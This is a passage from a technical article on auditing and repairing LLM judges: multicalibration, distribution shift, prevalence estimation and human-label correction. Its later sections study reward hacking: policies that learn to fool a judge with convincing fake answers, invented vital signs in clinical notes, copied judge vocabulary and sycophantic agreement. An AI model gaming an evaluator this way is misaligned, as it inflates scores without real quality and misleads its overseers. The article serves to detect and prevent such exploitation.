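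The certificate doesn't save computation either, because the customer must rerun the whole algorithm, including any search for violated groups. Ngo and Kim show that a general shortcut is impossible within the statistical query model. For some learning problems, the number of averages the customer must check grows exponentially with the square root of the VC dimension of the class, even if the customer and developer can exchange messages. The customer also needs at least query access to the original judge to compute its outputs on their own cases.

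Algorithms that make random choices are harder to certify. Ngo and Kim's result for them relies on an idealized public hash function and allows fresh randomness only a fixed number of times. Training a neural network on random batches uses fresh randomness at every step, so the result doesn't cover a typical neural search for violated groups. Even if it did, a certificate for a search that found nothing would prove only that the same search finds nothing on the customer's cases. It would not cover groups the search cannot find, or mistakes in the customer's labels.

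## Reusing an audited evaluator on new prompts and for new decisions

An audit covers the mix of prompts that its labeled cases came from, but developers rarely use a judge on exactly that mix. They launch a coding product, expand to a new country or replace the model whose answers the judge scores. They also use the same scores for several decisions, such as which answers to withhold and which to send to a person. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration can cover both situations without new human labels, if the group class is rich enough.

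### How the error changes with the mix of prompts

Let P be the distribution of cases in the audit and Q the distribution in the new setting. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how much more often a case occurs in the new setting. Suppose that people judge any given case the same way in both settings, so the true probability p*(x) doesn't change. Then

E_Q[Y − f(x)] = Σₓ Q(x) (p*(x) − f(x)) = Σₓ P(x) w(x) (p*(x) − f(x)) = E_P[w(x) (Y − f(x))].

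The average residual in the new setting equals the average residual in the old setting with each case weighted by its density ratio, w. Joint multiaccuracy bounds this weighted average if its class contains w. The evaluator's average error in the new setting is then at most α, even with no labels from that setting.

Suppose an auditor checks a judge on a mix with 20% coding prompts, and a developer then uses it where 60% of prompts are about coding:

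| Prompts | Share in audit | Share in new setting | Density ratio | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 60% | 3 | −0.08 |
| Other | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | +0.02 |

In the audit, the errors cancel because 0.2 × (−0.08) + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0. In the new setting, the average residual is 0.6 × (−0.08) + 0.4 × 0.02 = −0.04, so the judge overestimates the share of acceptable answers by four percentage points. The identity gives the same result from the audit data: 0.2 × 3 × (−0.08) + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.04.

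If the auditor had required an average residual of at most 0.02 within each of the two groups, the judge's average error would be at most 0.02 for any mix of them. A joint bound is less robust, because a bound of 0.01 on each group allows an error of 3 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035 in the new setting. If coding had made up only 1% of the audit, its density ratio would be 60, and the same bound would allow an error of about 0.6. For prompts that never occurred in the audit, the ratio is infinite and the audit gives no guarantee.

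The mix within each group also has to stay the same. Suppose half of the coding prompts in the audit concern Python and half concern Rust, and the judge overrates Python answers by 0.1 and underrates Rust answers by 0.1, so its errors on coding average to zero. If Python then grows to 50% of all prompts while Rust stays at 10%, the new average residual is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.04, even if the judge is right about everything else. The group class must separate the two languages to prevent this.

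### Universal adaptability

Statisticians usually handle such shifts with propensity scores. They collect unlabeled cases from the new setting, train a model to tell these cases from the old ones, and convert its output into an estimate of w(x). They then weight the old labels by this estimate. They have to train a separate model for each new setting.

Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), proposed doing the work once, in the original setting. The analyst makes a predictor multiaccurate over a whole class of possible density ratios, then averages its outputs over unlabeled cases from any new setting. They call a predictor universally adaptable if the resulting estimate is nearly as good, in every new setting, as reweighting with the best propensity score in a chosen class. The true ratio doesn't have to be in the class. For any weight c in the class,

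|E_Q[Y − f(x)]| ≤ α + E_P|w(x) − c(x)|,

because no residual is larger than 1. In the Python example, the closest weight that treats all coding prompts alike is 3, while the true ratios are 5 for Python and 1 for Rust. The second term is then 0.4, ten times the actual error, so a poor fit quickly makes the bound useless.

Kim, Kern and colleagues tested this on two US health surveys linked to death records. They trained models on data from 20,050 adults in one survey and estimated 15-year mortality in the other, which had a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, so using the first survey's average for the second gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Propensity weighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary random forest to 1.1, and the same forest after multicalibration to 0.5. Multicalibration also reduced the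 forest's error in 11 of 12 demographic groups. The exception was people aged 75 and over, for whom the error rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

A second experiment used Pew Research Center surveys to estimate voter turnout under artificial shifts of increasing strength. The error from reusing the old average grew steadily with the shift. Repair with ridge regression, a form of linear regression, kept the error low. Repair with decision trees kept it low only when a decision tree had also generated the shift, and left considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic formula. The choice of group class therefore matters even for a dataset with only five features, like this one, and text can shift in far more ways.

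Boosting may help because it covers sums of its corrections, not only single trees. Ye and Li extend the theory to this case and find that the benefit under a shift depends on how well these sums can represent the density ratio.

An auditor who has unlabeled prompts from the new setting can also estimate the error directly by weighting the old residuals with an estimated density ratio. The result is somewhat less precise than an estimate from the same number of new labels. In the coding example, the average squared weight is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2, so 10,000 old labels give about the same precision as 5,000 labels from the new setting.

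If the evaluator is multicalibrated over a class that contains w, the same identity applies within each confidence band, so the evaluator stays calibrated in the new setting as well as correct on average. A correct average alone is not enough for a developer who keeps only answers scored above 0.9.

### When people judge the same case differently

All these results assume that the human label depends on the case in the same way in both settings. If a case contains the full prompt and answer, this is mainly an assumption about the raters and their instructions. Suppose crowd workers accept 70% of a set of answers and experts accept 50%. A judge that correctly predicts the crowd workers' acceptance rate will overestimate the experts' rate by 20 percentage points on the same texts, and no reweighting of the old labels can reveal this error.

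The assumption can also fail because the evaluator's features omit relevant information. Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to proofs that look careful, and 70% of such proofs in the audit are valid. If a better model writes the new proofs, 90% of those that look equally careful may be valid. The full texts still determine which proofs are valid, but the density ratio now depends on validity, which the group class doesn't include. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested a similar shift by changing how common the positive label was in each group. Bias increased for every method it compared, because a score calibrated to the old rate still reflects that rate in the new setting. Training a model to exploit the evaluator's errors can cause a more harmful shift of this kind.

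*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to changes in the labels by letting the weights depend on both the case and the label. If the class contains these density ratios for all the new settings, adjusting the predictor's outputs can't improve it much in any of them. But a useful predictor of this kind may not exist. In the example with crowd workers and experts, the same texts have two different correct averages, so a judge without information about who is rating can't match both.

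### Estimating the share of acceptable answers

Developers often want only one number from a judge, such as the share of a new model's answers that people would accept. Statisticians call this prevalence estimation. A common method uses the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and corrects for its known error rates. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, corrects its LLM judge with the formula

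true share = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where TPR is the share of true cases that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of false cases that it accepts.

The formula requires these two rates to stay the same. Suppose people accept half of all answers, both in coding and elsewhere. The judge accepts 90% of good answers in both groups, but 50% of bad coding answers and 10% of other bad answers. With 20% coding prompts, the overall FPR is 0.18. When coding rises to 60%, the judge accepts 62% of all answers, and the formula gives (0.62 − 0.18) / 0.72 = 0.61, although the true share of good answers is still 0.5. An evaluator whose output averages 0.5 both on coding and elsewhere gives the correct share for either mix.

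*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) shows that estimators differ in what they assume stays the same between two settings. One assumes that cases with a given score have the same share of positive labels in both. Another assumes that positive cases have the same distribution of scores in both, and that negative cases do too. The second assumption suits a disease that produces the same symptoms everywhere. People's judgments of a text follow from the text itself, so it makes more sense to assume that the same text gets the same labels in both settings. Universal adaptability relies on this assumption.

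*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to LLM classifiers. It shows that calibration conditional on the features of a case is enough to keep prevalence estimates unbiased when only the mix of cases changes. Ordinary calibration and the usual corrections for error rates do not guarantee this. In a simulation, the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the bias of a multicalibrated estimator stayed near zero.

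Linder and colleagues also tried multicalibration on two tasks with real data, estimating employment in different US states from census data and classifying political texts from four countries with an LLM. It substantially reduced the bias in both. The second task is closer to an audit of an LLM judge, since texts from different countries can differ in many ways that a short list of features misses. They advise collecting calibration data that cover the main features on which the new populations may differ. An auditor who expects a judge to be used in several countries should therefore label some answers from each of them, even if one country supplies most of the current prompts.

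Such estimates can be wrong even when overall calibration error is low. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), a classifier predicted voters' race from their names with a calibration error of only 0.03 in Florida. The paper used these probabilities to estimate racial gaps in turnout, income and party registration. The intervals contained the true gap in five of twelve cases for turnout and income, and in none of six for party registration. One likely reason is that racial makeup differs by party even among people with the same name, which a classifier that uses only names can't account for.

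### Correcting the estimate with new human labels

A developer who can collect labels in the new setting can correct the judge's average without any assumption about the density ratio, by using prediction-powered inference with human labels for a random sample of the new cases. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) used this method on 17.7 million posts that an LLM had classified as antagonizing, critical or neither. Within the two political camps, the corrections were at most 4 percentage points. Among accounts that belonged to neither camp, the LLM overstated antagonism by 7.9 points and understated criticism by 9.3. The study could correct each camp separately because it had sampled posts from each for human labeling. It still assumed that the classifier's errors stayed the same over the study period.

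Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, choose which cases people should label as the cases arrive. Let π be the probability of asking a person about a case, and let R be 1 if a person labels it and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the method replaces the judge's output with

f(x) + (R/π) · (Y − f(x)).

Suppose the judge outputs 0.9 for an answer that people reject, and π is 0.1. Nine times out of ten, the value is 0.9. The tenth time, it is 0.9 + 10 × (−0.9) = −8.1. The average is 0, the correct label. This works for any output, so the estimate is valid even if the judge is inaccurate or miscalibrated, or if several judges share the same errors. A better judge only makes the estimate more precise.

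The method sends answers to people more often when their labels are hard to predict. An answer with a 50% chance of acceptance is about five times as likely to go to a person as one with a 99% chance, because the standard deviation of its label is about five times as large. Gao and colleagues estimate these chances from earlier labels and never let π, the probability that an answer goes to a person, fall below a fixed minimum. Without a minimum, people might rarely or never check the answers where the judge seems safest, and any labels they did give there would get very large weights.

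The developer can also look at the results at any time and stop when the interval is narrow enough. With an ordinary 95% interval, repeated looks raise the risk of stopping when the interval misses the true average. Gao and colleagues avoid this with an imaginary bet against each possible value of the average. If the value is correct, the bet is fair, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 5%. The interval excludes every value whose bet reaches 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that it never excludes the true average.

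On votes from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval of width 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest existing method. A developer who fixes the sample size in advance can get a 95% interval of the same width from at most about 385 random human labels, without using a judge. The method probably needs more labels mostly because it lets the developer stop at any time, so it makes sense for continuous monitoring but not for a single planned evaluation.

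The guarantee also assumes that all cases come from one fixed distribution. If a product's users change halfway through, the developer has to start again with new labels. Fifty separate settings at 870 labels each would require 43,500 labels.

### Choosing between repair and a new sample

New human labels are better when a developer needs one average in a few settings and can reach the right raters there. They are especially useful for high-stakes claims, or when the raters, the model or the product have changed in ways that nobody can describe as a density ratio. But they correct only the average and leave the judge's score for each answer unchanged, so best-of-N sampling and filtering don't improve.

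A multicalibrated evaluator is more useful when there are many settings, when labels from them would come too late, or when each score matters. Its guarantee is weaker because it depends on the group class and on stable labels, and the developer can't verify either from unlabeled prompts alone. In the earlier question-answering experiments, for example, confidence scores repaired on MMLU did much worse on PopQA than scores repaired on PopQA.

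The two approaches work well together. The correction can be inefficient when the score is on the wrong scale, so van der Laan and Van Der Laan (2026), in *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference*, first calibrate the score on the labeled cases and then correct the estimate with the same kind of labels. Repair by group can also reduce the number of labels needed. If a judge is 0.2 too high on half of the answers and 0.2 too low on the rest, these errors add 0.04 to the variance of the residuals. If the labels alone have a variance of 0.16, the developer needs 25% more labels for the same precision than if the errors were removed first.

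Even a small random sample of labels from the new setting is a useful check on a repaired judge. If the judge's outputs are around 0.7, 100 labels are usually enough to detect an average error of 0.15, but usually too few to detect one of 0.05.

### One score for many decisions

A developer may also use the scores on the same prompts for a new decision. Suppose showing a bad answer has a loss of 4 and withholding a good one has a loss of 1. If the judge outputs f, the expected loss is 4(1 − f) for showing the answer and f for withholding it, so the developer should show it when f is above 0.8. For escalation, suppose a wrong automatic verdict has a loss of 1 and human review has a loss of 0.25. The developer should then send every answer with an output between 0.25 and 0.75 to a person. Machine learning engineers traditionally train a separate model for each loss function.

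An omnipredictor supports all of these decisions with one set of scores. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from action a when the label is y, and let k(v) be the best action if the label is 1 with probability v. For a collection of losses and a class C of simple decision rules, omniprediction requires

E[ℓ(Y, k(f(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(Y, c(x))] + ε for every loss ℓ and every rule c in C.

Acting on the scores must be nearly as good as following the best rule in C, even if someone chooses that rule for the particular loss. Earlier work proved that multicalibration over C achieves this for all convex losses that change gradually with the action.

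Gopalan and colleagues, in their paper on loss minimization, give a simpler explanation using simulated labels. If the labels really came from the evaluator's probabilities, k(f(x)) would be the best possible action for every case, so no rule in C could beat it. It is then enough that two average losses stay nearly the same when human labels replace the simulated ones:

- the loss from acting on the scores, which depends only on the output and the label, so calibration is enough;
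- the loss from following each rule c, which depends on the case and the label, so multiaccuracy is enough, with the weight ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x)).

They call the combined condition loss OI. The distinguishers are differences between the losses of a rule and of the evaluator's own recommendation.

Calibrated multiaccuracy, which is calibration plus multiaccuracy on C, can replace multicalibration for any bounded loss if every rule in C gives only a yes or a no. It is also enough for the squared loss, the logistic loss and related losses when the rules are weighted sums. In preliminary experiments, Gopalan and colleagues found that a predictor with calibrated multiaccuracy was always competitive with the best linear predictor for each of several common losses, and sometimes beat it.

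The earlier example of 4,000 answers shows what the comparison with C includes. The judge scored 1,000 Swahili answers 0.9 or 0.5 at random, and it satisfied calibrated multiaccuracy exactly. With costs of 4 for each bad answer shown and 1 for each good answer withheld, the results are:

| Rule | Bad answers shown | Good answers withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 1,200 | 0 | 4,800 |
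| Show only other languages | 900 | 700 | 4,300 |
| Show only Swahili | 300 | 2,100 | 3,300 |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Show answers scored above 0.8 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| The same after multicalibration | 50 | 1,350 | 1,550 |

Applying the ordinary threshold to the judge's scores works better than any rule based on language alone, as the theorem guarantees. But a rule that uses both the language and the score does better, because it withholds the 500 Swahili answers that the judge scored 0.9. Multicalibration lowers their score to 0.7, so the ordinary threshold withholds them too.

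Ranking fits this framework if each case is a pair of responses and the action is to pick one. Best-of-N sampling chooses among several responses at once, so a guarantee about losses on single cases doesn't cover it directly. The losses also depend only on the label and the action, so if a bad medical answer does ten times as much harm as another bad answer, the developer needs a separate guarantee for medical prompts.

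### Near-best decisions can still be bad

Omniprediction compares the evaluator with the rules in C, which may all be poor. If C contains only rules based on length and topic, the earlier judge that outputs 0.5 for every proof is an omnipredictor, although a proof checker would make far better decisions.

Calibration alone gives an even narrower comparison. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) explains that acting on a calibrated predictor is optimal only among policies based solely on its outputs. Calibration does, however, let a developer reliably forecast the loss from acting on those outputs. In the example above, the developer can predict from the scores alone that 200 of the 2,000 answers above the threshold will be bad, which matches the labels. A developer can therefore learn before deployment whether a calibrated judge is too uninformative for the intended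 use.

Changing the prompts and the decision together requires a richer class. For yes-or-no rules, the comparison in the new setting depends on

E_Q[c(x) (Y − f(x))] = E_P[w(x) c(x) (Y − f(x))],

so the class must contain the products of density ratios and rules. If the share of coding prompts changes and a competing rule shows only short answers, the auditor has to check short coding answers as a group.

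## When a model is optimised against the evaluator

Selecting or training on an evaluator's scores makes high-scoring responses more common, including those whose scores are too high. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the scores without improving the responses. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a stricter definition, in which the optimised policy must have a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, says the typical sign is that the score rises while an independent measure of quality falls, though quality may also stay the same. In one example, a revised prompt copied an LLM judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the pass rate of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding defects stayed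 the same.

### Selection by score alone

The identity from the previous section weights the old residuals by the density ratio w(x). The bounds below for selection and training combine that identity with formulas for how optimization changes the distribution of responses, and they are not published theorems.

The simplest case is a developer who keeps every answer scored above 0.9. The density ratio then depends only on the score, so w(x) = h(f(x)) for some function h, and

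E_Q[Y − f(x)] = E_P[h(f(x)) · E[Y − f(x) | f(x)]].

Perfect marginal calibration is enough to make the inner average zero for every score, which makes the whole expression zero. If the kept answers have an average score of 0.94, people accept 94% of them. Keeping high-scoring answers therefore raises the true share of acceptable answers by as much as it raises the average score, so reward hacking can't occur.

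If calibration is only approximate, the guarantee weakens as it does for small groups. With an ECE of 0.01, the average error on the top tenth of answers can be as high as 0.1.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a response competes only with other responses to the same prompt. Let F(v) be the share of the policy's responses to that prompt with a score of at most v. A response with score f wins if the other n − 1 responses score lower, which has probability F(f)ⁿ⁻¹ if there are no ties. Any of the n responses may be the winner, so the density ratio is

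w = n · F(f)ⁿ⁻¹.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses this formula to compare best-of-n sampling with training. With n = 16, the highest-scoring responses become 16 times as common, and a median-ranked response becomes about 2,000 times rarer.

The ratio depends on the response's rank for its own prompt, so marginal calibration is no longer enough. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard, and one in ten responses to a hard prompt is a convincing fake:

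| Responses | Share of all responses | Judge's output | Acceptable to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 50% | 0.8 | 88% |
| Hard prompts, ordinary | 45% | 0.2 | 20% |
| Hard prompts, fake | 5% | 0.8 | 0% |

The judge is perfectly calibrated, because people accept 80% of all responses scored 0.8. But best-of-16 sampling returns a fake for 81% of hard prompts. The average score rises from 0.53 to 0.74, while the share of acceptable responses falls from 53% to 46%. This is reward hacking even by the strict definition. If the auditor adds "hard prompts" as a group and repairs the judge, the fakes score 0, and 54% of the responses chosen by best-of-16 sampling are acceptable.

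In general, the groups have to capture how scores are distributed on each prompt. An evaluator that is exactly multicalibrated on every group of prompts with the same score distribution remains right on average under best-of-n sampling, because the density ratio is constant within each group and score. Otherwise, the auditor can include the weight F(f)ⁿ⁻¹ in the class directly. Estimating it means sampling and scoring more responses per prompt, as in the rank calibration described earlier, but takes no human labels. If the joint error on this weight is at most α, then

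|average residual of selected responses| ≤ n · α.

For α = 0.01, the limit is 0.16 when n = 16 and 1 when n = 100, and a limit of 1 rules nothing out. The error can come close to the limit. If the top 1% of responses to every prompt score close to 1 and people reject all of them, the joint error is about 0.01, and best-of-16 sampling returns one of these responses 15% of the time.

Many cases are less severe. If a prompt has only two equally likely responses, neither can become more than twice as common, however large n is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which, for this reason, the usual formula greatly overestimates how far best-of-n sampling moves a policy.

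Errors spread over many ranks also do less harm than errors concentrated at the top. A formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that the average squared density ratio is at most n²/(2n − 1), or 8.3 for n = 16. If the average residuals at the different ranks have a root mean square of 0.01, the error after selection is at most 0.01 × √8.3, or 0.03. With reweighting, 10,000 old labels on ordinary responses estimate the error on selected responses about as precisely as 10,000 / 8.3, or about 1,200, new labels on the selected responses.

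Calibration isn't necessary for good selection either. Wahi points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the evaluator still picks the same responses.

### Training the policy

Training can shift the distribution much further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually maximize

average score − β · KL(new policy, original policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved and β sets the penalty for moving. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of the method, give the exact solution. For each prompt, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of every response by

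w = exp(f/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant for that prompt that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most exp(1/β). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves bounds of this kind for bounded rewards.

With β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, which is also the largest ratio in best-of-22,000 sampling. A joint error of α = 0.01 then gives an upper bound of 220 on the average residual, which can never exceed 1 anyway. The bound is informative only when α is below 0.000045.

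A rare exploit can come close to this worst case. Suppose one response in 22,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge output 1, and all others score 0. After training with β = 0.1, half of the responses contain the phrase. An auditor who labeled 10,000 responses from the original policy would have had a 63% chance of never seeing it. But if all scores on a prompt lie between 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio is at most exp(2), or 7.4. An auditor can check the range of scores without human labels.

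In practice, training rarely reaches the exact solution. It often stops earlier, which limits the shift, but changing some of a neural network's outputs can also change others. For example, rewarding long answers on one topic may lengthen answers on other topics. The density ratio then depends on features of the text, such as length, as well as the score, and the group class must include those features.

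The audit provides no guarantee for responses that the original policy never writes. Liu, Sun and Zheng show that conditions on a reward are vacuous for these responses, so their true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because every response it returns comes from the original policy. For trained policies, it is less clear which responses the guarantee covers. Wahi notes that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so the density ratio is finite, but a response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ will never appear in an audit.

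### When predictions change the outcomes

So far, people's verdict on a response has not depended on the evaluator's output. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. If a school predicts that a student will drop out and gives the student extra help, the student may graduate, which makes an accurate prediction look wrong. An LLM judge has a similar problem if raters see its score before they give their own verdict.

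In this setting, the true probability p*(x, a) depends on the case x and on a decision a. The predictor outputs a probability p(x, a) for every possible decision. Performative OI requires

|E[ℓ(x, h(x), Y)] − E[ℓ(x, h(x), Ỹ)]| ≤ ε

for every loss ℓ and every decision rule h in chosen classes. Here Y is the real label after the decision h(x), and Ỹ is a label simulated from the predictor for the same decision. A second condition requires the same for the rule that picks the best decision according to the predictor. If both hold, then for every loss in the class, acting on the predictor's outputs is at most 2ε worse than the best rule in the class.

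Kim and Perdomo's main example is education, but their setup also fits the training of a policy. The prompt is the case, the response is the decision, and the policy is the decision rule. Performative OI would mean that the evaluator correctly predicts the acceptance rate of every policy in the class, including policies that don't exist yet. In the earlier example with code and length, the judge that output 0.7 for every answer fails with an advantage of 0.2. A policy that learns to write long answers when it includes code and short answers when it doesn't gets 90% acceptance, but the judge predicts 70%.

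The guarantee is difficult to obtain for free text because the number of possible responses is extremely large. Kim and Perdomo's algorithm learns from decisions that the experimenter assigns uniformly at random, and its bound on the number of labels grows with the number of possible decisions. The method is feasible for choosing one of five writing styles. A rule that always picks one of k decisions has a density ratio of k relative to random assignment, so a joint error of α becomes an error of up to kα, as in best-of-n sampling.

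Kim and Perdomo also assume that the cases themselves don't react to the predictions. Their method can handle outside changes in the mix of prompts, as universal adaptability can, but not users who rewrite their prompts to exploit the policy.

### Choosing which responses to label

If auditors can't cover every policy, they can label the responses that training is likely to make common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a developer who collects a few labels, uses them to repair a judge, and then trains a policy on the repaired judge. They prove that the loss compared with training on the true reward is at most

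(1/2β) × (largest density ratio) × (variance of the repaired judge's error).

The variance is calculated over the labeled responses. The density ratio compares the policies that training might produce with the distribution of those responses, so labeling ordinary responses can make the variance small while leaving the ratio very large.

Their solution, envelope sampling, considers every reward within a set distance of the judge's scores. For each response, it takes the highest probability that training on any of these rewards could produce, then scales these values to sum to 1. This distribution minimizes the largest ratio in the worst case. To sample from it, the developer trains a policy on the unrepaired judge, draws responses from that policy, and keeps each with a probability that is higher for responses the policy rarely writes. The method assumes that the true reward is within the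 set distance, which developers typically can't verify.

In the first experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge scored the notes for completeness and gave credit for vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. For example, it gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and exact figures for four other vital signs, when the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal.

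To repair the judge, another language model rewrote its instructions after seeing eight labeled notes. These came either from the original policy or from the envelope. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs:

| | Before training | Judge repaired on ordinary notes | Judge repaired on envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge's score | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
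| Quality according to the reference | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |

Repair on ordinary notes did not stop the reward hacking. If 1.6% of notes contain invented vital signs, a sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including one. But this doesn't fully explain the failure, because in the one run where the paper prints the new instructions, those from ordinary notes also warned against inventing vital signs. In all three runs, instructions from ordinary notes capped or reduced the affected score, while those from envelope notes cut it to the minimum.

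The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference in invented vital signs runs from 5 to 41 percentage points. The reference verdicts came from GPT-5.6 Terra rather than a physician, so the experiment shows how well the repaired judge matched a stronger model.

The second experiment had exact labels. Qwen3.8-27B chose between two answers to a trivia question after the user had suggested the wrong one, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was initially wrong 3.1% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the exact solution for β = 0.25, which had an error of 37.7%. The error was still above 33% with 256 labels on ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% when the same number of labels came from the envelope. Labelling all 116 possible answers at least once took about 450 random draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from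 the original policy.

An appendix tests a simpler method, which labels the responses of a policy trained on the unrepaired judge, without reweighting. It worked nearly as well as the envelope. Its error on the trivia questions was 4.8%. After 64 updates in the clinical task, it left 1 of 192 notes with three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary notes. The envelope was clearly better only in simulations where the judge overrated several faults by different amounts. The trained policy then concentrated on the most overrated fault, so its responses rarely showed the others. Most developers could therefore start with the simpler method.

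### Training on a calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a more favorable result in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They work at FuturixAI and tested the company's own typed decision model as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. The decision model output a probability that each final answer was correct, without access to the correct answer. They calibrated this probability by Platt scaling, fitting two constants to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, and kept the constants fixed during training.

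The training algorithm sampled eight answers to each problem and made those with above-average scores more likely. After 100 steps, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark had changed as follows:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random numbers | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The softmax judge used the same 27-billion-parameter base model as the decision model, but took its probability from the predicted next word.

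Agnihotri and Kapoor used the answer key to check all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during each run. The decision model had an ECE of 0.074 on these answers, compared with 0.141 for the softmax judge. The decision model's average output stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy learned to exploit it.

The results were worse in a separate run that trained only on hard problems, the 1,758 that the original policy had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The decision model's average output was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key, although this difference could be due to chance.

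Marginal calibration allows this kind of error. Two constants fitted to a mixture of problems can't correct easy and hard ones separately, so the "hard problems" group still had an average residual of −0.11. The gap isn't necessarily a sign of reward hacking, because a judge that can't tell how hard a problem is for the policy will tend to overrate answers to problems chosen because the policy fails them. And the share of wrong answers that the decision model judged correct stayed at 9 to 10% during this run. Code showed a similar group error in a test on other models' answers, where only 74% of the code answers scored above 0.9 were correct.

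It is also unclear how much calibration helped the policy. The algorithm subtracts the average score of the eight answers, so an error that is the same for all of them has no effect. Training depends on whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones to the same problem, and the decision model was also better at separating them. Its 1.3-point lead over the softmax judge after training was within the margin of error. The study covers one run per reward, one small policy and only mathematics.

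### Whether the two studies conflict

Labels on ordinary notes did not protect a judge in one study, while labels on other models' answers seemed sufficient in the other. Part of the confusion is that the studies use "on-policy" differently. Dandapanthula and colleagues mean responses from the original policy, which they label before training, whereas Agnihotri and Kapoor mean responses from the policy as it changes, which they use only to measure calibration.

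The judges also started with different faults. The clinical judge gave credit for vital signs whether or not the doctor had reported them, and the trivia judge rewarded agreement by design. The decision model was asked whether an answer was correct, and it already ranked correct answers above wrong ones most of the time. Platt scaling didn't change that ranking, because with a positive slope it keeps scores in the same order. Platt scaling would not have helped the trivia judge, which would still have scored the wrong answers higher.

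The amount of optimization may matter too. Agnihotri and Kapoor used β = 0.001, which in theory allows a density ratio of up to exp(1000), but 100 steps with a small model probably stayed far below that limit. A longer run might produce an exploit that did not appear in this one.

The studies are therefore compatible. Calibration can persist through moderate training when the judge has no rare fault that earns a high score, and labels from ordinary responses are a poor way to find out whether it has one. Agnihotri and Kapoor's proposal for hard problems, recalibrating on about 100 labeled hard answers, also amounts to collecting labels where the judge is wrong. A direct test would plant a rare exploit in the decision model, repeat the two-constant calibration, and train until the policy either found the exploit or stopped improving.

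### Auditing during training

Developers can also audit the evaluator several times as the policy changes. Suppose they divide training with β = 0.1 into ten stages, each of which uses β = 1 and starts from the previous stage's policy. If the evaluator stays the same, the ten stages together have the same exact solution as one run with β = 0.1. But within a stage, no response becomes more than exp(1), or about 2.7, times as common. If each audit limits the joint error to 0.02 on a class that includes the next density ratio, the average error during the following stage is at most 0.054.

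By the earlier calculation for 10,000 combinations of group and band, this guarantee takes about 760,000 labels over ten audits. Each audit needs fresh labels because each stage produces different responses, so the earlier savings from reusing one test set don't apply. Less ambitious audits need far fewer labels. With outputs around 0.7 and 95% confidence over all ten audits, estimating a single average residual to within 0.05 takes about 660 labels per audit, or 6,600 in total. Doing the same for 20 separate groups takes about 225,000 in total.

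A different form of repeated labeling is already common in iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model between rounds. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe this as laborious and slow, so they try to choose better labels before training. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a limit on the calibration error of the policy's own confidence during training, which also requires labels at every checkpoint. An answer key can supply those labels for factual questions, but raters are needed at every checkpoint when the target is human preference.

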